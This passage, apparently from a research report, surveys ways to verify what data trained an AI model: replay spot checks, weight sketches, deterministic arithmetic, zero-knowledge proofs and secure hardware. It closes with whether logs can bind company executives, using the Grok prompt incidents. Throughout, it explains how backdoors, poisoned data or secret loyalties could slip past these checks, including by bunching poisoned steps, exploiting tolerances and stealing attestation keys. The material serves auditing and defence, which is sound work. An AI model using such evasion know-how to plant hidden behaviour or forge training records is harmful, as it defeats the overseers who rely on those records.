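The random number depends on the finished step, so the trainer cannot know beforehand which steps the recorder will replay. The trainer might still restart the whole run until none of the false steps were selected for replay, so the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure. That rule could cause problems for large runs, which often crash and restart.

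Every record contains the hash of the previous one, and the recorder signs each with a key that it uses only once. The state after each step must match the state before the next, so an extra update between two recorded steps would break the match. When the developer saves a checkpoint, the recorder adds a hash of all the checkpoint's weights and a few weights that it picks at random.

The recorder also seals the update program and measures its size, because a program with a hidden dataset could train the model on data that is not in any recorded batch.

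#### The sketch

Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the recorder condenses them first. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns, and hashes the result:

sketch = H(θQ)

If a row has 1,000 weights and Q has 10 columns, the sketch reduces the row to 10 numbers, each a differently weighted sum of all 1,000 weights. Changing the row without changing the sketch would require a change δ for which all 10 sums are zero. If δ altered 10 weights or fewer, there would be 10 equations in at most 10 unknowns, and because Q is random, the only solution would almost certainly be no change at all. An undetected change must therefore alter at least 11 weights in the row, or at least *l* + 1 if Q has *l* columns.

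During a replay, the recorder re-runs the update and compares the new sketch and full optimiser state with the recorded ones. It also compares one randomly chosen weight, which gives it some chance of finding a change the sketch missed.

#### The data hashes

The recorder computes an ordinary secure hash of each batch, so that any later change to the batch can be detected. It also computes a faster rolling hash over every run of tokens of a set length, which lets a verifier search the record to show that a particular passage was present in the recorded batches or absent from them. The search finds only exact matches, because a reworded passage would have different hashes.

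#### The tests

Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences while the recorder replayed 1% of updates. The system caught nearly every attack that was large enough to poison a model, based on earlier studies. Detection rates closely matched Liu and Sharma's predictions, and the system was much better at detecting added data than Choi and colleagues' memorisation test.

Tests of the system's overhead covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model split across two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system works best when processors spend a lot of time waiting for each other, because the recorder can copy the optimiser's state while they wait.

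### How many false steps a spot check catches

Suppose that *k* recorded steps are false and that the recorder replays each step independently with probability *p*. A single false step escapes replay with probability 1 − p. All *k* escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Catching one is enough, because a single failed replay discredits the record.

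| False steps | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 25% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 94% |
| 25 | 22% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Liu and Sharma spread their changes uniformly over the run, which makes them easier for a spot check to catch. In the experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor. If those documents were spread over 250 steps, a 1% spot check would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false step. If a batch held several hundred documents, all 250 could fit into a single step, and the chance would fall to 1%. It is an open question how well a backdoor learned in one step would survive the rest of a long run. But Seddik and colleagues measured their attacks over single-step updates, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a few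 false steps are harmless.

The remedy is to replay more steps, which takes much less compute in post-training than in pre-training. If the 25 undeclared steps in the worked manifest had been false entries in a 525-step log, replaying 1% of the log would probably have missed them. Replaying a quarter of it would almost certainly have caught at least one. An auditor who replayed every step would catch even a single false entry, but would need about as much compute as training the model again.

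Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the table. Leaving out a negligible term for somebody breaking the cryptography, it puts the chance that a record with at least *k* false updates passes at no more than

(1 − p × g/N)^k

where N is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a change must alter for the sketch to miss it. The fraction g/N is there because the theorem covers an attacker who has fitted a change to the sketch and left the optimiser's state correct. Only the single weight that the recorder picks at random can then expose the change. With a billion weights, a *g* of 21 and 1% of steps replayed, even 300 such steps would have a guaranteed detection rate of less than one in ten million.

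An ordinary false step is much easier to catch. If somebody trains on a different batch, replaying the recorded batch should give a different sketch and optimiser state, so the table's odds apply. The evidence that sketches catch fitted changes is experimental. Liu and Sharma optimised a 100-million-parameter model to try to change its behaviour on chosen text while keeping the sketch the same, but the sketch still detected every attempt they report. Hashing all the weights after a replayed step is another defence, and it would restore the table's odds for any change, provided the replay reproduces honest weights exactly.

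### Whose machine does the replay?

Liu and Sharma's recorder runs on the trainer's own machine, next to software that the trainer controls. In their security proofs, they assume that an established cryptographic method, such as a zero-knowledge proof, verifies the recorder. The fast version instead hides its signing keys inside an obfuscated program. It relies on what they describe as an engineering assumption, that the trainer cannot extract the program's code, imitate the program or alter it unnoticed. They report only one attempt to break this protection, an eight-hour session with an AI agent, which failed, and they had no full professional audit. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, but an AI company suspected of sabotaging its own model would have skilled engineers and months to study the program.

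Liu and Sharma tested their method on pre-training runs. It should work for any update program that takes weights and data and returns new weights, including supervised fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and Liu and Sharma make no claim about what somebody may have hidden in its weights. The starting checkpoint therefore needs its own record, as Jia and colleagues required in 2021. Replaying the recorded run also cannot establish whether undeclared training took place afterward.

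In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) have the auditor do the replay. A client pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a record of every step and saves the full training state at intervals: the weights, the states of the optimiser and random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. The provider seals the record when the run ends, and a public source of randomness then determines which steps the auditor will check. For each chosen step, the auditor starts from the last state saved before it and re-runs everything up to that step, so the steps in between are checked too.

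A prototype audit tested this approach on 100 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, with two false reports and a skipped update planted in the record. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the record reported zero change to the weights and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two planted faults also caught them. The prototype drew its random numbers locally rather than from a public source, and it checked hashes of the batches without proving that the batches belonged to the committed dataset.

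Xia and colleagues also tested whether the auditor could save work by concentrating on steps that looked unusual in the provider's own reports. When the learning rate was secretly quadrupled at some steps, targeting the most unusual steps cut the audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many steps were affected. When updates were skipped, which did not look unusual, targeting took 38% longer than choosing steps at random. Setting the number of checks also required knowing where the faults were. An auditor can use warning signs to add checks, but should keep a good number of random ones, since proof-of-learning had problems because it relied on a rule that attackers could anticipate.

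### Getting the same result twice

All these checks are simpler if an honest replay gives exactly the recorded weights. Rounding can prevent this, because processors round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum of 1.004 is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the chip, the number of chips, the batch size and which lane finishes first.

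The auditor can set a tolerance for rounding differences between hardware, but Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposed that the trainer log how it rounded intermediate results, so that an auditor with different hardware could round them the same way. More recent work tries to make the arithmetic itself repeatable.

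Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same kind of machine and software, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. An auditor with the same chips as the company needs only determinism. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched bit for bit. Recording training this way made it 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a larger slowdown for longer texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from deterministic arithmetic. Hashing and committing added less than 1%, but Xia and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves far fewer weights to hash than full fine-tuning.

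Companies have their own reasons to make training deterministic, since this makes faults easier to trace. *DASH* (2026) describes determinism as increasingly standard in industry, even though it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a faster way to schedule part of the calculation. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 made a frontier training system deterministic from end to end. An auditor with matching hardware and access to the data could therefore, in principle, exactly replay training by at least one leading developer.

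Training takes longer when it must be reproducible across different chips. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anybody could replay any step on an ordinary CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer. They fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the order of the data, and published all the training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Volunteers can verify the whole run together by each checking a few steps. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

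CertiSum takes much less computation, but works only for training with a particular 4-bit number format. Products of 4-bit numbers are often short enough for the processor to add without rounding, and an exact sum is the same in any order. CertiSum checks which sums the processor can calculate exactly and uses a slower exact method for the rest. In 200-step experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights, so an outside auditor might not need the same brand of chip as the company. On the larger inputs tested, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with the same format and ordinary rounding.

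### Replaying reinforcement learning

In the worked manifest, each step of run RL-07 used 128 attempts at customer requests and 16 example answers. To verify step 300, an auditor would load the weights from just before it, check that those weights generated the 128 attempts, rerun the grader and the reward model to check the scores, and then repeat the update. Checking that the weights generated the attempts is harder than repeating the update, which is much like replaying a fine-tuning step.

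Generating the model's outputs again from the recorded random seed may not reproduce them, because if rounding changes one token, everything the model writes afterwards can change too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that this happens when the type or number of GPUs or the batch size changes, even if the model always picks its most probable token. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on one 7-billion-parameter model in which such changes shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points and changed the length of answers by thousands of tokens.

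*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) traces progress on reproducibility to September 2025, when the company Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as the main cause of varying outputs. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the processor splits its sums, so a model's answer to one user can depend on how many others are asking. When the sums were split the same way regardless of batch size, an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical output 1,000 times in a row. The first version of this method reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

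Reinforcement learning adds a complication because developers often use one program to generate attempts and another to train on them. Even with the same weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text. An auditor who sees a discrepancy must work out whether somebody tampered with the transcript or the programs rounded differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the discrepancy by making both programs add numbers in the same order, however many GPUs each uses.

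An auditor can also check existing text without generating it again. In *TOPLOC* (2025), whoever runs the model saves a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations with each output. The auditor runs the finished text through the model that supposedly wrote it and compares fingerprints. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the existing tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences. In tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The fingerprints took up less than a thousandth of the space of the raw calculations.

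*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC in an actual reinforcement learning run, where untrusted machines generated the model's attempts. Verifying the attempts was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The organisers could save more time by checking only a random sample, because operators did not know which outputs would be checked and lost rewards for bad ones. A similar check should detect whether an insider at an AI company has replaced some of the model's attempts with conversations written elsewhere.

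A matching fingerprint shows that the recorded weights processed the text as the record claims, but not that the 128 attempts were the only ones. Somebody could generate many more and keep those that favoured a particular person, and each would still be the model's own output. *INTELLECT-2* therefore checked how its machines sampled text as well as their calculations. The recorded seed for text sampling in the worked manifest has the same purpose, because it determines which four attempts each request should get. An auditor can check the attempts against the seed exactly only if generation is deterministic, so for reinforcement learning a company would need deterministic generation as well as deterministic training.

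An auditor cannot regenerate everything in a transcript. A web page that the model read during an attempt may have changed since. The auditor can confirm that the model wrote its own side of the exchange but has to rely on the record for the page's contents. For simulated tools, such as a test suite or a mock office, the company can let the auditor run them again by committing to the environment's code and starting state.

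## The case for mathematical proofs and secure hardware

To replay a company's training, an auditor needs its weights, data and code. Companies treat these as trade secrets, and post-training data may include private conversations with users, so the company has to trust the auditor. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) points out that a company and those seeking an audit often cannot agree on an auditor. The paper also considers multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. By its estimate, training an eight-layer image model this way could take up to 5 petabytes of network traffic, at a cost of $450,000.

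Supporters of a third approach want an auditor to be able to verify training without trusting the company or seeing its data. One way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs. The other is secure hardware, in which a chip signs a statement of what it ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call both trusted computers because each can certify that a given output came from a given program and input.

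### How a proof of training works

In a proof of training, the company commits to its data, its starting weights and its final weights. It then proves that training on that data, by an agreed procedure, turns the starting weights into the final weights. The auditor sees the commitments and the proof. Luck and colleagues explain that such a proof system needs three properties: an honest company can always produce a proof that passes, a company whose proof passes must possess data and weights that fit the claim, and the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true.

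The company begins by writing the training calculation as a very long list of equations in whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the equation for division with rounding. To show that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the company must find a remainder *r* such that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For example, 17 divided by 5 is 3.4, which rounds to 3. The left side of the equation is 39. If *b* is 3, then *r* is 9, which the rule allows. If the company claims 4, *r* would have to be −1, and if it claims 2, *r* would have to be 19. The rule allows neither, so only the right answer fits. One fine-tuning step can take several million equations like this.

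The proof system packs the equations into polynomials, because checking them one at a time would be slow and would expose the numbers. The company commits to the polynomials, and the system then tests them at a random point that the company cannot influence. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *p* points to choose from, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. With a degree of about a million and 2^254 possible points, that is roughly 1 in 2^234. Extra random terms in the polynomials keep the tested values from revealing the data.

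### ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit in 2024 to apply this to neural networks. It works in four steps:

1. The company commits to every item in the dataset and publishes the commitments in sorted order. Training starts from random weights or from a public model.
2. A public source of randomness decides the order in which training uses the items.
3. For each batch, the company proves that it calculated the model's outputs, the gradients and the new weights correctly.
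4. The company publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

Chained training proofs deal with completeness better than a manifest can. Each proof starts from the weights where the previous one ended, so an insider who secretly added an extra batch would have no valid proof for that update, and the chain would break. As with a replay check, the guarantee covers only the recorded run, so a private starting checkpoint needs its own proof.

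Once the chain is complete, an auditor can ask questions about the hidden data. The auditor writes a function F(data, weights), and the company publishes the answer with a proof that it ran F on the committed data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this with a copyright audit, which checked whether any image in a training set of 1,020 flower pictures resembled a rightsholder's work. The audit cost $108. An auditor of a language model might ask how many fine-tuning conversations mention a certain politician, or which public figures come up most often. The second question is more useful to an auditor who has no particular person in mind. The company can refuse any question whose answer would reveal too much.

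ZKAudit's models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one update on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained the models in full but did not prove a whole training run. They estimated that the proofs would cost as little as $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy.

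The ZKAudit paper lists two major limitations: the system reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against data poisoning. A company could commit to several thousand poisoned conversations, train on them as promised, and get a valid proof.

### Proofs for fine-tuning language models

Proving fine-tuning takes less computation when the company uses LoRA, because only the small add-on matrices change and the proof can treat the rest of the model as fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports proving times of 16.8 seconds a step for smaller add-on matrices and 31.2 seconds for matrices twice the size. Verifying the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. At those speeds, proving 500 steps in sequence would take about 2.3 to 4.3 hours. The paper does not give the name or size of the fine-tuned model, so it is hard to know how well these figures apply to other models.

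The system can prove which data a run used in two ways. With a public random seed, the auditor can work out which items belonged in each batch and check them against the committed dataset. Alternatively, the company can keep the selection secret and prove only that every item came from that dataset, which makes proving 6.4% slower. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a rule that medical examples make up no more than 5% of a pass through the data. For post-training, a quota on examples from any single contractor would also make sense. Quotas depend on the labels in the dataset, though, and a proof cannot show whether someone labelled an example honestly.

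When the experimenters raised the learning rate or changed an optimiser setting without declaring it, the proofs failed immediately. But the calculation uses approximations, so the proof accepts any new weight within a small interval around the expected value. The paper argues that nobody can exploit these intervals because the system enforces them at every step. Fang and colleagues exploited the tolerances in proof-of-learning, so researchers should try to attack this system before auditors depend on it.

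Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid proving the training steps at all. In their scheme, an authority such as a hospital signs a commitment to a dataset. The company fine-tunes a model on that dataset and calculates the change in each layer's weights, ΔW. It then combines the change with a vector *v*, which it derives by hashing secret values tied to the signed dataset:

B = ΔW · v

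The company proves that it calculated B correctly, that ΔW is the difference between the old and new weights, and that the authority's signature is genuine. Namazi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 800 medical training examples, and ran the prover on a laptop. They report a proving time for 32 layers of 1.45 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another.

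Both times are impressive, but the proof establishes much less than the ZKPROV paper suggests. The equation holds for any ΔW, including one that came from different data. A company could obtain a signed dataset, train on something else, and still calculate a correct B. The paper's formal definition of a forgery covers only datasets the authority never signed, so it doesn't rule this out. ZKPROV may suit a hospital that wants a signed label on a model it already trusts, but an auditor looking for off-record data needs proofs of the updates themselves.

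### Proofs at frontier scale

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that earlier proofs were slow because of how researchers had built them, not because of a fundamental limit. It cites VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove a single LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model. Like ZKAudit, VeriLoRA replaces floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, so its proof describes a slightly different calculation from that of an ordinary training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the original floating-point calculation, including its rounding.

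The company would start by committing to a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the company proves one complete training step on them, which ties the description to what its machines do. During the run, the processors hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain to freeze it, and only then chooses which steps and results to test. The company recalculates those results on its own processors and proves that selected numbers match the frozen hashes and follow correctly from one another.

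They test selected numbers because the usual shortcut for checking a matrix multiplication does not work with rounding. To check that C = A × B, a verifier can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

With exact numbers, the test almost always catches a wrong C and takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again. With rounding, even a correct C can fail because the two sides add numbers in different orders, so the auditor instead picks random entries of C and has the company prove each one. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all. If one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 95%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hashes and other safeguards to catch many smaller changes, but acknowledge that they have no theorem for this.

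Even with sampling, they estimate that proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving a pre-training run of 100,000 steps in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself. They suggest about 10,600 challenges instead, for about $326,000. Most would test a single calculation within a step, and only ten would cover a complete step. A single false step would therefore have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen for a full proof, so the auditor would again be relying on the odds of a spot check. Post-training runs are shorter. If each step cost the same, proving a 500-step run in full would cost about $7 million, which a large company could afford for an important model.

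The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning. An extension would have to prove that the model generated its attempts from committed random seeds, and any reward model would need a proof of its own training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks that a fixed rule can grade, which would avoid the need for a reward model. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Several of the largest models are of this type.

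Most of the performance figures are projections. In the researchers' main measurement, deterministic arithmetic slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, with the higher figure for longer texts. The total slowdown of 2% to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model is an estimate, as are the proving times and the 36 months allowed for a working prototype. The researchers know of no zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a full language model in a processor's own arithmetic. If such a proof is infeasible, they say, the protocol will need a redesign.

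| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Small image classifiers | Every update | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image | Single updates implemented; full runs estimated |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not stated | Every LoRA update | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Implemented |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | One LoRA update | About 250 seconds | Implemented |
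| ZKPROV | 8 billion parameters | A signed dataset and a change in weights, without the training between them | 1.45 or 122 seconds | Implemented |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion parameters | Sampled pre-training steps | Seven hours per full step on 1,024 GPUs | Projected |

### How a sound proof can certify the wrong thing

In the attack by Luck and colleagues, a company trains honestly on data designed to fit the auditor's test. This is possible because in many certification schemes the company can see the auditor's test data before committing to a model, either because the data is public or because the auditor hands it over. The company can then prove a true statement about a misleading score without breaking any cryptography. The attack worked against certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy, and a standard statistical test for whether the training and audit data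 came from the same source did not expose it.

Luck and colleagues' remedy is to have the company commit before the auditor draws fresh test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The auditor stops using this data once the company has learned much of it. They prove that a model that passes such an audit also has the certified property in general, up to a small error.

A secret loyalty could go undetected within that small error. If a password triggers the loyalty, ten thousand fresh conversations would almost certainly not contain the password, and the model could pass with a perfect score. Fresh data prevents the company from preparing for the test, but the auditor still has to choose a test that would reveal the loyalty.

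Proofs about the contents of a dataset have a similar weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a company to prove, from a random sample, that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of its data. In one audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed 14,979 samples to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point. If a dataset of a million documents included 250 poisoned ones, they would make up 0.025% of the data, and a sample of that size would contain about four of them. Even if the classifier flagged all four, the measured share would be far smaller than the margin of error. A company could run the classifier on every item and let a vetted reader see whatever it flags, but this would require more computation and reduce secrecy.

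The proof systems also rely on assumptions. One version of ZKAudit uses shared parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and its proofs are trustworthy as long as at least one participant was honest. Many of these systems also use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* tested an alternative called a STARK, which can rely on hashes instead. Its final proof was 5.7 megabytes, compared with 4.1 for the other type. The extra size is a small drawback for a record that has to last for years.

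### What secure hardware measures and signs

Secure hardware avoids the work of proving every calculation by using a chip to certify the software that did it. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and records what the machine has loaded. When the machine starts, it hashes its firmware, bootloader and important system files. The TPM chains these hashes in a register, much as a step log chains its entries. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the result depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. The TPM signs the register with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip. An auditor who knows the correct value for the approved software can compare it with the signed value to see whether anything was different.

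*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system that extends this to fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, developed it with the company Mithril Security. AICert first measures the machine and its software. It then records the training code and settings, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM ties them together in a signed certificate. An auditor who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate. Nobody has to repeat the training or write it as equations, so the method could in principle cover reinforcement learning.

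AICert was a proof of concept that worked only for fine-tuning on public data, using machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet say that the project had not addressed the detection of poisoned data, so their suggestion that it would let a verifier confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is not reliable. The auditor must also review the training program, because the certificate would still be valid if the program read a second, undisclosed folder.

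Allen and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of integrity. A trusted computer can show that it ran a program correctly and that it fetched data from a particular source, but not that the source's data was correct. If a contractor's server supplies poisoned examples, the hardware can certify only that they came from the contractor.

A TPM records what a machine loads but does not protect the calculation while it runs. Confidential computing protects it by running the program in an area that the machine's own administrator should not be able to read or change. Recent Nvidia AI chips have a confidential computing mode that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, blocks the host system from reading the chip's memory, and signs a report on the chip's firmware and settings. The report does not list the training data, so the software in the protected area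 has to hash the data.

Large models also run on many chips at once, and an auditor would want a signed record of what passes between them. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, current confidential computing has neither the interface nor the speed to hash that traffic continuously. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* relies on the hardware for less. A protected area attests to the data-selection code and the training settings, while a zero-knowledge proof covers the arithmetic. Using the protected area added 3% to 6% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the proofs.

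### When the company owns the building

Secure hardware works best against attackers who can reach a machine only through its software. An engineer with an administrator's password should not be able to extract the signing key or change the measurements, but someone who can open the server has more ways to try.

Two research projects from 2025 showed that physical attacks on secure hardware can be carried out with inexpensive equipment. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues defeated protections from Intel and AMD with a device costing about $50, fitted between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 on newer servers to recover the keys that sign attestations, which let them produce false statements that passed verification. They also showed that the attack undermines Nvidia's confidential computing, because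 its guarantees depend partly on the main processor's attestation. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to defend against physical attacks of this kind.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a cloud provider and trusts the provider's staff not to open them. It is a serious problem when the company under suspicion owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server offline to open it. A stolen attestation key is worse than one compromised machine, because its holder could sign a clean record for a training run that never happened. The signature would be valid, so an auditor could not tell from it alone that the record was false.

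The remedies are mostly physical. A neutral operator could host the final stages of post-training. Auditors could seal the servers in tamper-evident enclosures, inspect them without warning, and accept attestations only from machines on a list they keep. These measures would make an attack harder to hide, but they would also give the auditor a permanent role inside the data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also see a problem with relying on a few chip makers, particularly for agreements between countries. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

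With a zero-knowledge proof, even a company that tampered with all its own processors could not prove a false statement about its committed data without breaking the cryptography. Full proofs of fine-tuning are therefore especially valuable when the suspect is an executive, and they may already be practical for LoRA runs of a few hundred steps.

The frontier design gives up some of this independence because it proves only samples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry that a company could invent consistent records for calculations that never took place, so they want an outside check. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a device that copies and hashes the traffic between servers, and the company's records have to match it. A weaker version uses network cards that sign their own reports, which leaves the auditor relying on secure hardware again. The auditor's device would have to hash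 at least 400 gigabits per second, and an open design that outsiders could verify does not yet exist. Neither version captures traffic between chips inside the same server. A small enough post-training run could fit inside one server, leaving the device with nothing to record.

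## The case that records cannot bind a company's leaders

Manifests, replay checks, proofs and secure hardware all need the company's cooperation, because someone there has to install the recorder, decide which runs it covers and give auditors access. The rest of the company can insist on this when the suspect is an engineer, but it isn't obvious who would if the suspect were the chief executive. Sceptics conclude that no record can bind a company's leaders and that money spent on these records would do more good elsewhere.

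The premises of this case come largely from people who want better records. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can override controls and sway internal reviews. They expect the danger to be greatest if AI capabilities jump suddenly, before the company's governance can catch up. They cite three precedents for concentrated power without accountability: the blood-testing company Theranos, the energy company Enron, and Volkswagen, which agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations of cheating on emissions tests. They recommend stronger insider-threat programmes, which look for employees who might misuse their access, but Banerjee says he does not know how well these work against senior staff.

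### From the log to the executive

The argument has four steps:

1. Employees run the log. They write its software, administer its storage and hold its signing keys.
2. Those employees answer to the executives, who can promote, reassign or dismiss them.
3. An executive can therefore have an input left out of the log, or entered under a harmless description.
4. The log records what the executives allow, so a clean log is weak evidence that they did nothing wrong.

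In this argument, executives could get around the record without breaking a hash or forging a signature. An executive might say that a confidential project is too sensitive for the usual record, and the security team might grant an exception, as it has for projects that really were confidential. Every entry in the log would still be true, but the project would be missing its usual record. A company can narrow this gap by reporting each exception to its board and an outside auditor, but the executives would have to accept that rule and follow it.

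The argument's second premise is that everyone whose cooperation the log needs answers to the executives, so the argument fails if one of these people does not. An outside key holder could be that person, but only if they had the power to hold up a training run or a release and the executives could not replace them. An outsider who signs whatever the company sends would not be enough, because they would sign an incomplete record as readily as a complete one.

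The third step also assumes that employees obey quietly. An executive who wanted to train on off-record data would once have needed help from engineers and administrators, any of whom might object or talk. AI agents are weakening this constraint. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that agents write more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. Agents led under 1% of its research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. An executive who can give the work to agents needs help from fewer people. The people who still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, are senior, and they include chief executives.

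### The Grok incidents

The closest public cases involve the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation.

In February 2025, users reading Grok's publicly visible prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

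Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an answer about killings of farmers. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. It said the change had circumvented its code review, and promised to publish its prompts and add checks on employees who edit them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

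The February instruction and the May replies were public, so there is little doubt about what Grok did. The only account of who changed the prompt, and at whose request, comes from xAI, which named nobody in either case and did not explain how the May change got past review. Outsiders cannot tell from xAI's statements whether whoever changed the prompt acted alone, and the statements are not evidence that an executive gave the order.

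Both changes were also to prompts, not training data. A prompt is short enough for a company to read in a minute and reverse almost as quickly, and editing it doesn't change the model's weights. The incidents show that xAI's internal review failed twice in three months, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on internal review for training data. But they don't show that a record with outside readers would fail. In February, outside readers caught what xAI's reviewers had missed because they could see the prompt. Companies won't publish their post-training data, but an auditor with access to it could do a similar check.

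A change from July 2025 fits the sceptics' argument better. xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed. This was company policy, so nobody had to get around a review. A training record would show a decision like this with all the right approvals. The record could not prevent the decision, but it could make the decision, and any loyalty it created, harder to keep secret.

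That month, Grok also posted Nazi references. xAI traced them to an update in code upstream of the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A complete record of post-training would not have covered that code, so a company needs a separate record of the software around the deployed model.

### What sceptics would fund instead

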